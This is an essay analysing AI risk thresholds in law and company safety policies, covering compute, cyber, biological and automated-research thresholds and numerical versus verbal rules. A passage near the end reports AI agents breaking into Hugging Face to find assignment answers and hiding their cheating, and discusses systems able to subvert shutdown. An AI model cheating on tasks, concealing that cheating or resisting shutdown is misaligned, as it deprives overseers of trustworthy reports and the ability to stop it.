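Companies would save money if they had to meet one set of requirements. An incident involving a model above every threshold could require a report to South Korea within 24 hours, to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, as well as a report to the EU.

Agreeing on a common threshold would save companies little by itself. Suppose a full evaluation costs €5 million and a notification costs €50,000. If four countries use the same threshold but each require their own evaluation and notification, a company pays €20.2 million. If their thresholds differ but they all accept one evaluation, it pays at most €5.2 million. Companies that want lower costs should therefore care more about common tests and mutual recognition than about whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

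Harmonisation could also prevent companies from moving to the country that demands least, though this danger is smaller than it first appears because the laws mostly apply based on where a system is used. South Korea's Act covers foreign companies whose systems affect Korean users, so a developer can't escape it by training abroad unless it also gives up those users.

Governments may weaken their laws to attract investment. South Korea's ministry said its draft put promoting AI ahead of regulating it, and France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to help their companies. Weak rules in one country can also hurt people in another, since a criminal can use a model in the first country to attack a hospital in the second. A common minimum would address these problems better than identical laws, because it would keep countries from setting rules that are too weak while letting them set stricter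 ones.

The third argument is that regulators could compare evidence. If evaluators in one country measure how many amateurs complete a laboratory step and those in another use a written quiz, neither can tell whose model is more dangerous. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU Act and California's law leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts don't agree on what those are.

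If every country used the same test, they would all miss the same dangers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Countries could reduce these problems by sharing some tests and keeping others secret.

### Arguments against harmonisation

Countries tolerate different amounts of risk, so a single threshold may be wrong for some of them. A country with excellent hospitals and disease surveillance could reasonably accept a model that worries a country without them. This is a good reason to vary threshold levels and consequences, but not the method of measurement. Two countries can run the same trial and act on the result at different points, one when 5% of amateurs succeed and the other when 10% do.

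Countries can also learn from each other's choices. Brookings, a US think tank, describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence for later regulation. Because the EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26, regulators could learn whether models between the two pose dangers that the higher threshold misses. European regulators would have to share their findings in a form that Californian officials can use. Different thresholds are also a poor way to learn about catastrophes, because the harm from one country's mistake may spread to others.

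New York's RAISE Act illustrates the worry that countries will settle on the weakest common rule. The original version covered smaller models distilled from larger ones using more than $5 million of computing, according to an article on the legal website JD Supra. The amended version dropped this rule, which California's law doesn't have. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that New York adopted California's revenue test and cut its penalties.

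Although New York copied parts of California's law, it kept its own shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and its disclosure statement has no equivalent in California's law. The final law was stricter than California's but weaker than New York's first version. A common minimum would have let New York keep the rule on distilled models, although companies might still have lobbied against exceeding that minimum.

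Copying can also make a number look better supported than it is. The Korean ministry cited the EU's 10^25 and the American 10^26 and chose the higher figure, giving foreign regulatory trends and advances in technology as its reasons. The American figure goes back to the 2023 executive order, which gave no justification for it. Three laws now use 10^26, but they didn't arrive at it independently, so their agreement is weak evidence that it's the right threshold.

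The last objection is that a shared threshold is slow to change. If changing it required every country's consent, one government could block an update while the largest training runs grew almost fivefold a year. Countries could avoid this by agreeing on the metric and the method but leaving each government free to change the level it applies. California's law favours national alignment over international alignment. When the state's technology department recommends new definitions, it must consider international thresholds but follow a federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow.

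### The Seoul commitments and later summits

The main international agreement on thresholds came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes their commitment to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

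The commitments gave companies a common duty to have thresholds, but each company could still choose its own metric, level and tests. By December 2025, METR had found capability thresholds in only 9 of the 12 company policies it examined, and conditions for halting development in 8.

In Seoul, 27 governments and the EU signed a separate statement. They said they would work on identifying thresholds for severe risk and aimed to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris summit ended without common thresholds, and the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign its final statement. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading companies made new commitments on other subjects, such as sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

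### How company thresholds differ

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares the policies of three leading companies as of April 2026. The table paraphrases their thresholds and gives the lower one where a company has two.

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Removes bottlenecks to larger attacks, for example by automating whole operations against fairly well-defended targets |
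| Biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Automated AI research | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Progress accelerates "substantially" from historical rates | A generation's improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

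Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on the harm that results from a model's use, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, for example if few criminals had access to it.

Anthropic's earlier policy described dangerous cyber capabilities but said that the exact threshold was not yet clear. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the category in February 2026. That April, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as having "High" cyber capability, which led to extra safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack but crossed no cyber threshold, because the company had none. Anthropic's policy therefore did not require such precautions, though the company may have taken some anyway.

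These wordings can change quickly. Anthropic's policy has since reached version 3.4, which keeps the doubling test for automated AI research.

Companies could try to agree on common thresholds themselves, but they would risk breaking competition law by coordinating with competitors. Constantin reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government in September 2026 for a waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety.

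### Expected harm from cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to translate these wordings into a common minimum with a shared method of measurement. For cyberattacks, it uses expected harm per year:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the harm with the model minus the harm without it, summed over ten types of attack. The baseline without AI is $500 billion a year (90% range $100 billion to $1 trillion), an external estimate of the global cost of cybercrime.

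For ransomware against large companies, the study assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. It then assumes that a model like Mythos Preview leads to 5,000 more attempts, 60% of which succeed. The additional harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

This calculation applies the higher success rate only to the additional attempts. If existing attackers used the model too, all 55,000 attempts would have a 60% chance of success, and the additional harm would be $32 billion.

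Across all ten types, the study estimates $67.9 billion of additional harm a year if anyone can use the model online. The estimate depends on how the company releases the model:

| Type of access | Additional harm per year |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
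| Only approved customers can use it | $0.32 billion |
| Only the company can use it | Less than $0.01 billion |

The study compares these figures with $1 billion, the property damage threshold for a catastrophic incident under California and New York law. Getting below that threshold would require safeguards that reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level with unrestricted online access.

The conclusion about public access holds under large changes in the assumptions. With the lowest baseline, the additional harm is still $13.6 billion. The study leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders, but even if that help cancelled out all the additional harm from low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain. The conclusion about approved customers is much weaker, because the figures for how well safeguards work are the researchers' own guesses.

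The comparison with $1 billion is also misleading. The laws refer to damage from a single incident, but the study adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Its largest item is $19.2 billion from about 1.9 million successful phishing attacks costing $10,000 each, none of which comes near the legal definition of a catastrophe.

The 60% success rate is also uncertain. It comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion for ransomware to about $1.7 billion. The researchers acknowledge this difference but don't resolve it.

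### The proposed cyber threshold

The study proposes a series of thresholds. A model crosses the lowest if it can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, so it would have needed extra safeguards, as would Mythos Preview. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown software flaws and breaking into well-defended targets without human help.

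The harm estimate does little to support the lowest threshold. If the model never completes the simulated attack and the other assumptions stay the same, the estimate falls only from $67.9 billion to $49.9 billion, still far above $1 billion. The researchers say their threshold is based on the change from no completions to some, not on the dollar figures. This makes the threshold easy to verify but doesn't explain why the danger becomes unacceptable at that point.

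The rule is also more sensitive to chance than the study suggests. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But with the type of interval it uses, one success in any number of attempts is enough. If a model's true success rate is 10%, it has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, so two regulators who each ran ten would reach different conclusions about 45% of the time. To agree more often, they would need to run more attempts or pool their results.

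### Why biology yields no number

The companies' wordings are most alike for biological weapons, but the study could not derive a threshold for these weapons. Researchers can check assumptions about cyberattacks against crime records and simulated networks. Almost no sophisticated biological attacks have occurred in modern times, so researchers have no record of how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people an attack would kill.

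The study divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly and a 0.1% chance of completing the other five stages. A model that guarantees correct planning only doubles the overall chance of success, from 0.05% to 0.1%. The practical stages matter more, but most tests measure knowledge, and leading models already score near the maximum on some of these tests.

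Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also make an attack look harder than it is. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Laboratory automation could make the practical stages easier, so a low estimate may not stay valid for long.

Anthropic's laboratory-protocol trials show how limited the current evidence is. People using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just below the company's warning level of 2. Its successor, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both results could be due to chance.

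The study therefore only describes what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps an attacker at each practical stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulations. The model would cross the threshold if, for example, it more than doubled the attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulations. Nobody has yet collected these estimates.

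### A speed limit for AI progress

For automated AI research, the study measures the pace of progress and does not estimate harm. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at five times the earlier rate for at least three months.

The three-month figure comes from comparing two companies' policies. Under Anthropic's threshold, progress at double the normal speed for a year produces one extra year of progress. Under OpenAI's, progress at five times the normal speed for three months produces 15 months of progress, which is also a gain of one year. OpenAI's policy gives the duration only as "several months", so the thresholds match only if that is read as three.

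The study tested the rule on Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The model scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is an improvement of about 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the rate of about 16.4 points a year for Anthropic's earlier models. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

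This rule is the closest of the three to being usable, but the companies don't yet use the same measure. Anthropic calculated its scores from benchmarks it chose itself and warned that they could not be compared with the public index. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. Faster progress might come from buying more chips rather than from automation, but the researchers reply that a sudden acceleration could justify precautions whatever caused it, because society would have less time to prepare.

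The study uses the five-fold rate because it is compatible with all three companies' wordings. The rate is therefore a common minimum, and it is less demanding for Anthropic than the company's own policy. Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models when it declared its threshold for automated research met. Such a forecast would not count under the common test, which includes only progress that has already happened.

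## Whether thresholds should be numerical

OpenAI's threshold for automated AI research specifies how much faster progress must become, while Google DeepMind's refers only to progress that accelerates "substantially". Lawmakers can likewise define a threshold with or without a number. The surveyed experts were lukewarm about numerical thresholds, even though they strongly supported verifiable and enforceable ones, and numbers seem to make thresholds easier to verify and enforce.

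Thresholds range from purely verbal ones to single numbers, with several steps in between. The table orders some examples by how much they leave for someone to decide later. Two are company thresholds for cyberattacks, collected in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

| Kind of threshold | Example | What someone must still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
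| Verbal standard | "Meaningful uplift" for attackers with low to medium skill (Microsoft) | How much help is meaningful |
| Words with a number | Breaking critical infrastructure becomes at least 10 times cheaper for an expert (Magic, an AI company) | What it cost before |
| Harm figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (California's SB 53) | How likely the harm must be |
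| Range | A yearly chance of catastrophe between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 (invented) | Which end applies to a given model |
| Single number | 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | Which operations count as training |

### The figures in California's law

SB 53 uses its harm figure to define "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to harm on that scale in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

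The figures settle how bad the harm must be, but not how likely it must be or how much of it must be due to the model. Suppose analysts estimate that the chance of a poisoning that kills 200 people this year is 0.10% without a new model and 0.15% with it. One official could call the model's contribution material because it raises the risk by half, while another could call it immaterial because the added chance is only one in 2,000. Both accept that 200 exceeds the law's figure of 50, so that figure doesn't resolve their disagreement.

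The law also leaves companies free to state their own thresholds in words rather than numbers. A large developer only has to publish how it "approaches" defining and assessing its thresholds. This requirement is weaker than the one Jackson and colleagues describe, which would oblige developers to specify measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call a precise law a rule and a general one a standard. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In 1992 Louis Kaplow argued that the two differ mainly in when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while courts and officials decide much of the content of a standard afterwards, so people who want to obey a standard have to predict what courts and officials will decide.

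A precise threshold is therefore worth its initial cost if the law applies often enough. Suppose that working out the threshold costs €2 million and saves the company and the regulator a combined €100,000 in each later case. The rule breaks even after 20 cases. If new techniques make it obsolete every year, it needs 20 cases a year to break even. A rule for selecting large models could easily reach that number, since dozens have passed 10^25 FLOP. Far fewer models may come close to a threshold for biological weapons, so a standard could be cheaper there.

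Kaplow's reasoning needs an adjustment for catastrophes, because a court that works out what "meaningful" means after an attack is too late to prevent it. That is a reason to decide before the model's release, but not necessarily to use a number, since a regulator can apply a verbal standard to a finished model before the company sells it.

Colin Diver, another legal scholar, proposed three tests for a precise rule: whether its words have a clear meaning, whether people can apply it without great effort, and whether it produces the intended results. The EU's compute threshold and the earlier poisoning example do well on different tests.

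| Threshold | Clear? | Easy to apply? | True to its purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | Yes, apart from disputes over what counts as training | Fairly, using the company's records | Weakly, because compute is a crude proxy for danger |
| More than 7% of amateurs complete a hard laboratory step | Yes | No, because a trial may need thousands of people | More closely, if that step really holds attackers back |
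| "Meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon | No | No, because evaluators must first agree on a meaning | Yes |

Improving a threshold on one criterion can make it worse on another. The EU lets providers contest their classification and lets the Commission designate models that fall below the threshold. Both provisions help the threshold serve its purpose, but they also make it harder for a company to predict how its model will be classified.

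California's law contains a version of the first two tests. When the state's technology department recommends new definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine who is covered, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These factors favour numerical thresholds, especially ones based on compute.

### The case for numbers

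Undefined words such as "meaningful" prevent observers with the same evidence from agreeing on whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Jackson and colleagues complain. Supporters of numerical thresholds expect numbers to solve this problem, but they do so only if everyone measures the same thing. Many company thresholds don't specify whether they apply to the model alone or to a model used by a novice or an expert. If a model completes 5% of simulated attacks with a novice and 40% with an expert, observers can't tell whether it exceeds a 20% limit until the law specifies who should operate it.

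Numerical thresholds should also let companies predict their duties, although this depends on the metric. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but it can't know before training whether a model will pass the 7% limit, however precise that limit is. It does know which trial the model will face, so it can budget for it and prepare safeguards. A regulator could also make a verbal threshold more predictable by publishing examples and past decisions.

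The third premise is that numbers leave less room for self-serving judgement. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to decide that the model's help to attackers isn't "meaningful". If the threshold were a number, the company would have to dispute the measurement or change the threshold, and outsiders could notice either.

Some companies have dropped specific thresholds from their AI safety policies or drafts. Google DeepMind's policy once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of "substantially accelerating" AI research, but version 3.0 dropped the figure. OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later removed this. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds that the final version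 left out in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

The companies may have had good reasons for the changes, such as doubts about the numbers. The numbers didn't bind the companies but made the changes easy to see. SB 53 makes such changes even easier to see, because a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

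### How rare numbers are in company policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, also measured how often companies use numbers. It scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria. A score of 0% meant a policy did not mention the subject, and 10% meant it barely did. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for capabilities and other signs of risk. None scored above 10% on numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get around them. No company stated both how severe and how probable a harm it would accept.

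The few published harm figures differ widely. xAI's figure covers attacks that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would count under xAI's figure but not OpenAI's.

The scores are the researchers' judgements of published text, and companies may use figures internally that they don't disclose. The criteria also come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which already use numerical limits, so a policy without numbers was bound to score badly. A company could improve its score by adopting a number too lax to matter, because the researchers checked whether commitments were present, not whether they were good. The study is therefore strong evidence that numbers are rare, but it provides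 no evidence that adding them would make models safer.

A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. The researchers suggest that companies have failed to adopt known methods of governance, whereas good methods of measuring AI risk may not exist yet. This may help explain why numerical thresholds are rare.

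### The case against numbers

The most serious objection to numerical thresholds is the lack of reliable risk estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, describes a workshop at which 22 experts discussed the available data. Test scores can indicate that a capability exists, but not how often people would use it to cause harm. Incident records often leave out AI's role. As more attackers use AI, researchers will find it harder to learn how successful attackers would be without it.

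The calculations are shaky too, because most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent. If two stages of an attack each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing both is 1% if the stages are independent, but 10% if everyone who completes one can also complete the other.

This is a good reason not to ban models based on an estimated probability of catastrophe. It doesn't count against numerical thresholds for training compute, and it counts less against thresholds for success rates in a trial, which evaluators can measure without guessing how many attackers there are. Verbal thresholds have the same problem, because an official who calls a risk "material" has also estimated how likely the harm is, only without writing the estimate down.

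Another objection, that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence supports, applies to risk estimates rather than to thresholds. A speed limit is set at exactly 50 km/h to make it usable, although nobody believes that driving suddenly becomes dangerous at that speed. A company that reports a risk of 0.4% when it could as easily be 0.04% or 4% is being falsely precise, and a law can require it to report that range.

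Critics also worry that developers will find ways to stay under a published number without reducing the danger, as Goodhart's law predicts. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that experts at the 2025 AI Action Summit left open how to make thresholds harder to game. But companies can also exploit a vague threshold by interpreting it in their own favor, which requires no engineering. Gaming is most harmful when the metric measures the danger only indirectly. If a law instead limits how much a model helps attackers in a realistic trial, developers can stay below the limit by making the model less helpful to attackers, which is what lawmakers want.

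The last objection is that numerical thresholds hide value judgements. SB 53 treats 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage as equally serious, which equates one casualty with $20 million of property damage. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, used 100 casualties and the same sum, or $10 million per casualty. The figure had fallen to 50 by the time of a later Assembly analysis. These thresholds imply an exchange rate between casualties and money, even if lawmakers didn't intend to set one.

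Anyone can do this calculation and object to the result. People applying a phrase such as "severe harm" must make a similar comparison, but they do it in their heads. Numerical thresholds are more transparent in this respect, though they can still favour harms that are easy to count.

### What casualty figures miss

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten real incidents. Five met the criteria for escalation, two warranted only an alert and three needed neither.

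The criteria worked well for single, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They worked less well for harm spread over many people. At the peak of one incident, users of xAI's Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image would cross a threshold for severe harm, so the researchers assessed the images together.

The incident did not exceed level 3 in any category of harm on the paper's numerical scale, and escalation required level 4. The scale described deaths and financial losses better than humiliation or distress. Yet the paper classes the incident as one to escalate and puts its combined severity at level 4 or 5. The decision therefore seems to have rested more on judgement than on the scale.

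Gomez and colleagues see a similar gap in SB 53, where a data breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both of the law's numerical thresholds. The gap is narrower for physical harm, because two of the four kinds of incident that developers must report (unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control of the model) require only a death or bodily injury.

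The researchers also found verbal criteria hard to use. The EU AI Act counts some breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents. To apply this criterion, a developer would have to list the relevant legal obligations, decide what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data.

They cite the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, known as DORA, as a middle course. The rules use several moderate figures, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in losses. A firm can check these figures quickly, and an incident that looks minor on one measure may be serious on another.

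Gomez and colleagues propose watching for unusual changes in ongoing harms. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A threshold of 100,000 people would be crossed every week and soon stop being informative. Crossing a threshold of 0.10% would show that the problem was getting worse, but setting it there would also mean accepting 0.07% as normal.

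The test covered only ten incidents, and the researchers were testing their own criteria, which other people might apply differently. They also didn't compare verbal and numerical versions of the same threshold, so the test can't show which is more reliable. It does show that a law that relies only on casualty and damage figures can miss large harms.

### Calculating a threshold for cyber risk

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to handle uncertain estimates. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states, and each link shows how one variable affects another. The probabilities can come from tests, crime records or expert opinion, and the network recalculates them when new evidence arrives.

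Phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people into revealing passwords or other data, is their example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawmakers want to prevent successful phishing from doubling within a year. Analysts think there is a 40% chance that a new model writes messages as well as an expert, and a 50% chance that email filters remain effective. The chance of a doubling depends on both:

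| | Filters effective | Filters ineffective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model writes as well as an expert | 20% | 60% |
| Model does not | 5% | 10% |

The average chance is 40% with an expert-level model and 7.5% without one. Weighted by the probability of each case, the overall chance is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 7.5%, or 20.5%. If tests then show that the model writes as well as an expert, the estimate rises to 40%, which would exceed a legal limit of 30%. If evidence later shows that the filters are effective, the estimate falls to 20%, below the limit again. A capability threshold would not reflect this last change, because the model's capabilities are the same.

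Researchers have data for some of these variables. In one experiment the paper cites, 54% of recipients clicked on automated phishing messages, about the same share as for messages from human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. Other data are harder to use. Recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but the count doesn't show how much of the increase was due to AI.

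The proposal is still far from a usable legal threshold. The paper's phishing network is only an illustration, and its sample threshold refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". The researchers admit that this wording keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in company policies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that standard networks can't represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to better filters, and that their tables grow quickly. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs a table with 1,024 rows.

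Even a perfect network would produce only the 20.5% figure, not a judgment about whether it is intolerable. Jackson and colleagues accept that society has to make that judgment. For now, a network seems more useful for finding out which assumptions matter most than for proving that a company broke the law.

### Two proposals from 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, sets its threshold in words. According to its sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor"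 traits. Common Dreams, a news site, lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the capabilities the bill would prohibit.

Because the bill would impose a ban, misreading it would have serious consequences. Its phrase "human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, and current models already outperform most people at many tasks. Lawmakers could instead ban any system that beats the median professional on at least 90% of a list of 500 tasks. Evaluators would agree more often about which systems are banned, but a developer could keep its model legal by making it fail 51 of the tasks. The 90% cutoff would also have no clear connection to whether a system could disempower humanity.

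A rule that no AI system may subvert shutdown would not need a numerical threshold, but evaluators would still need to know what shutdown command to give, what access the system should have, and whether anyone may tell it to resist. A coding agent with administrator access could probably disable a shutdown program if its user asked. A ban on the capability itself might therefore cover many ordinary products, far more than a ban on resisting shutdown without instructions would.

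A red line against AI that can subvert a shutdown command needs a precise description more than it needs a number, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, looking for answers to their assignment, and that they tried to hide their cheating. Officials could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the agents were able to subvert a shutdown command, since escaping containment is a different ability.

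In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This proposal gives a number for the wait but not for the threshold that triggers it, so someone still has to decide which models are much stronger.

The benchmark index from the earlier discussion of automated AI research could provide a numerical threshold. Suppose a model counted as much stronger if it scored at least 15 points higher than its predecessor. Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, would have triggered a wait. Two successive models that each gained 8 points would not trigger one, even though their combined gain would also be 16 points. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait.

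The threshold's level would matter at least as much as the length of the wait. Between those two Claude models, scores rose by about 43.6 points a year. At that pace, a 15-point gain would occur almost three times a year, and a company would spend roughly 175 to 260 days a year waiting. At the earlier pace of 16.4 points, it would wait about once a year. The real totals would be lower because the waits would slow progress. A rough number is still easier to accept here than in a ban, because a false alarm would delay a model by a few months instead of blocking it entirely.

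### Why experts may be lukewarm

We can only infer why the experts were ambivalent. They may have thought that some types of threshold need a number and others don't. They may also have wanted numbers for initial screening but not for final decisions.

Others may like numbers in principle but distrust today's measurements. That distrust and the differences between types of threshold would each produce many neutral answers and little outright opposition, as the survey found. Dislike of false precision probably explains less, because the statement also allowed ranges. Researchers could test these explanations by asking about each type of threshold separately and asking whether better measurements would change respondents' answers.

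### From principles to rules

If distrust of measurement is part of the reason, support for numbers should grow as measurement improves. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar path for regulating advanced AI. Lawmakers would start mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely supervise how companies apply them, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. The requirements would then probably become more specific. Specific rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they adapt less well to change and can encourage companies to meet the letter of a rule without serving its purpose.

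The recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. Even if the second is true, it may not be enough, because judging practices takes time in every case and the EU AI Office is short of staff. Its officials can check a figure against 10^25 FLOP much faster than they can decide whether a company has sufficiently reduced systemic risk. *From Principles to Rules* also assumes that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, which is more plausible for the largest companies than for a start-up.

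The EU AI Act already combines the two approaches, with a number to select models and a general duty to mitigate their risks. A regulator could make the general part more precise as it gains experience. Suppose it has assessed 12 models for "meaningful" help with biological weapons, and found it only in the 5 cases where more than 7% of amateurs completed the hard laboratory step. It could then publish 7% as the threshold for a rebuttable presumption of meaningful help. Companies would know what to expect, and the regulator could still correct a bad result. But if the early trials were poor, the published figure would carry their errors into later decisions.

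Industry practice may not produce numerical thresholds on its own, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have all removed some numbers from their policies. A law could require each large developer to publish the figure it uses for every capability threshold, or explain why it has none. Regulators could then compare developers' figures before choosing one themselves.

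## Trade-offs between the criteria

A threshold that does better on one criterion often does worse on another, so lawmakers have to choose between the criteria, unlike the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed. Some of these conflicts come from the available metrics and would affect any law. Others come from how a law is written, and better drafting can reduce them.

### How the metrics compare

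The hardest conflict is between verifying a threshold and justifying it. Training compute is easy to check but a weak guide to danger, while estimated risk is a better guide but harder to check. Heim and Koessler say such trade-offs will often arise, and in 2024 they gave 11 possible metrics a preliminary rating on seven features.

The table uses their ratings for four metrics wherever a feature matches a criterion. They didn't rate a developer's spending, so that column draws mainly on Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* argues that laws should apply to large AI companies instead of particular models.

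| Criterion | Training compute | Capability tests | Estimated risk | Number of users | Developer's AI spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justified: link to danger | Medium | Medium to high | High | High for some risks, low for others | Good for company-wide risks, poor for small developers |
| Verifiable by outsiders | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Fairly high, through company accounts |
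| Enforceable: hard to avoid | High | Low to medium | Medium | High | Fairly high, if the law counts related companies together |
| Future-proof: need for updates | Medium | Medium | Low | High | Lower than for compute |
| Harmonised: what countries must agree on | Which operations count | Common tests | Common risk models | Who counts as a user | Which spending counts |
| Allows for uncertainty: main doubt | Whether compute tracks danger | Whether the tests missed an ability | How attackers will behave | How popular an unreleased model will be | Whether small developers have dangerous models |

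Some of these ratings look generous. In their text, Heim and Koessler call capabilities difficult to measure and verify, and easy to game, which is harsher than the table's ratings. A "medium" for verifying risk estimates also seems too high, since outsiders can check only the inputs.

Ease of measurement and a close link to harm don't always conflict. If a danger grows with a model's popularity, as with biased answers that affect millions of people, the number of users meets both criteria. But nobody knows that number before release, and it is irrelevant if someone steals the model first. For dangers that arise before release, lawmakers who rely on a single metric still have to choose between one they can check and one that follows the danger closely, though better tests would make the choice easier. In 2025, Erben and colleagues still considered compute the best proxy available before release,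 because the alternatives scored worse on the features that regulators need.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says outsiders can repeat a risk evaluation, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring the developer's chips. Heim and Koessler rate compute as easier to verify, because a cloud company can confirm how much a developer used without seeing the model's design. The two assessments differ because they concern different outsiders. A university researcher can test a model once it is on sale but can't inspect a data centre's records, while a regulator with access to those records can check the compute before there is a finished model to test.

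Heim and Koessler also disagree with the California experts about how long a compute threshold lasts. They rate its need for updates as medium, while the California experts warn that it may need updating very frequently. Later evidence on growth in training runs favours the California experts' view.

### Thresholds based on the developer

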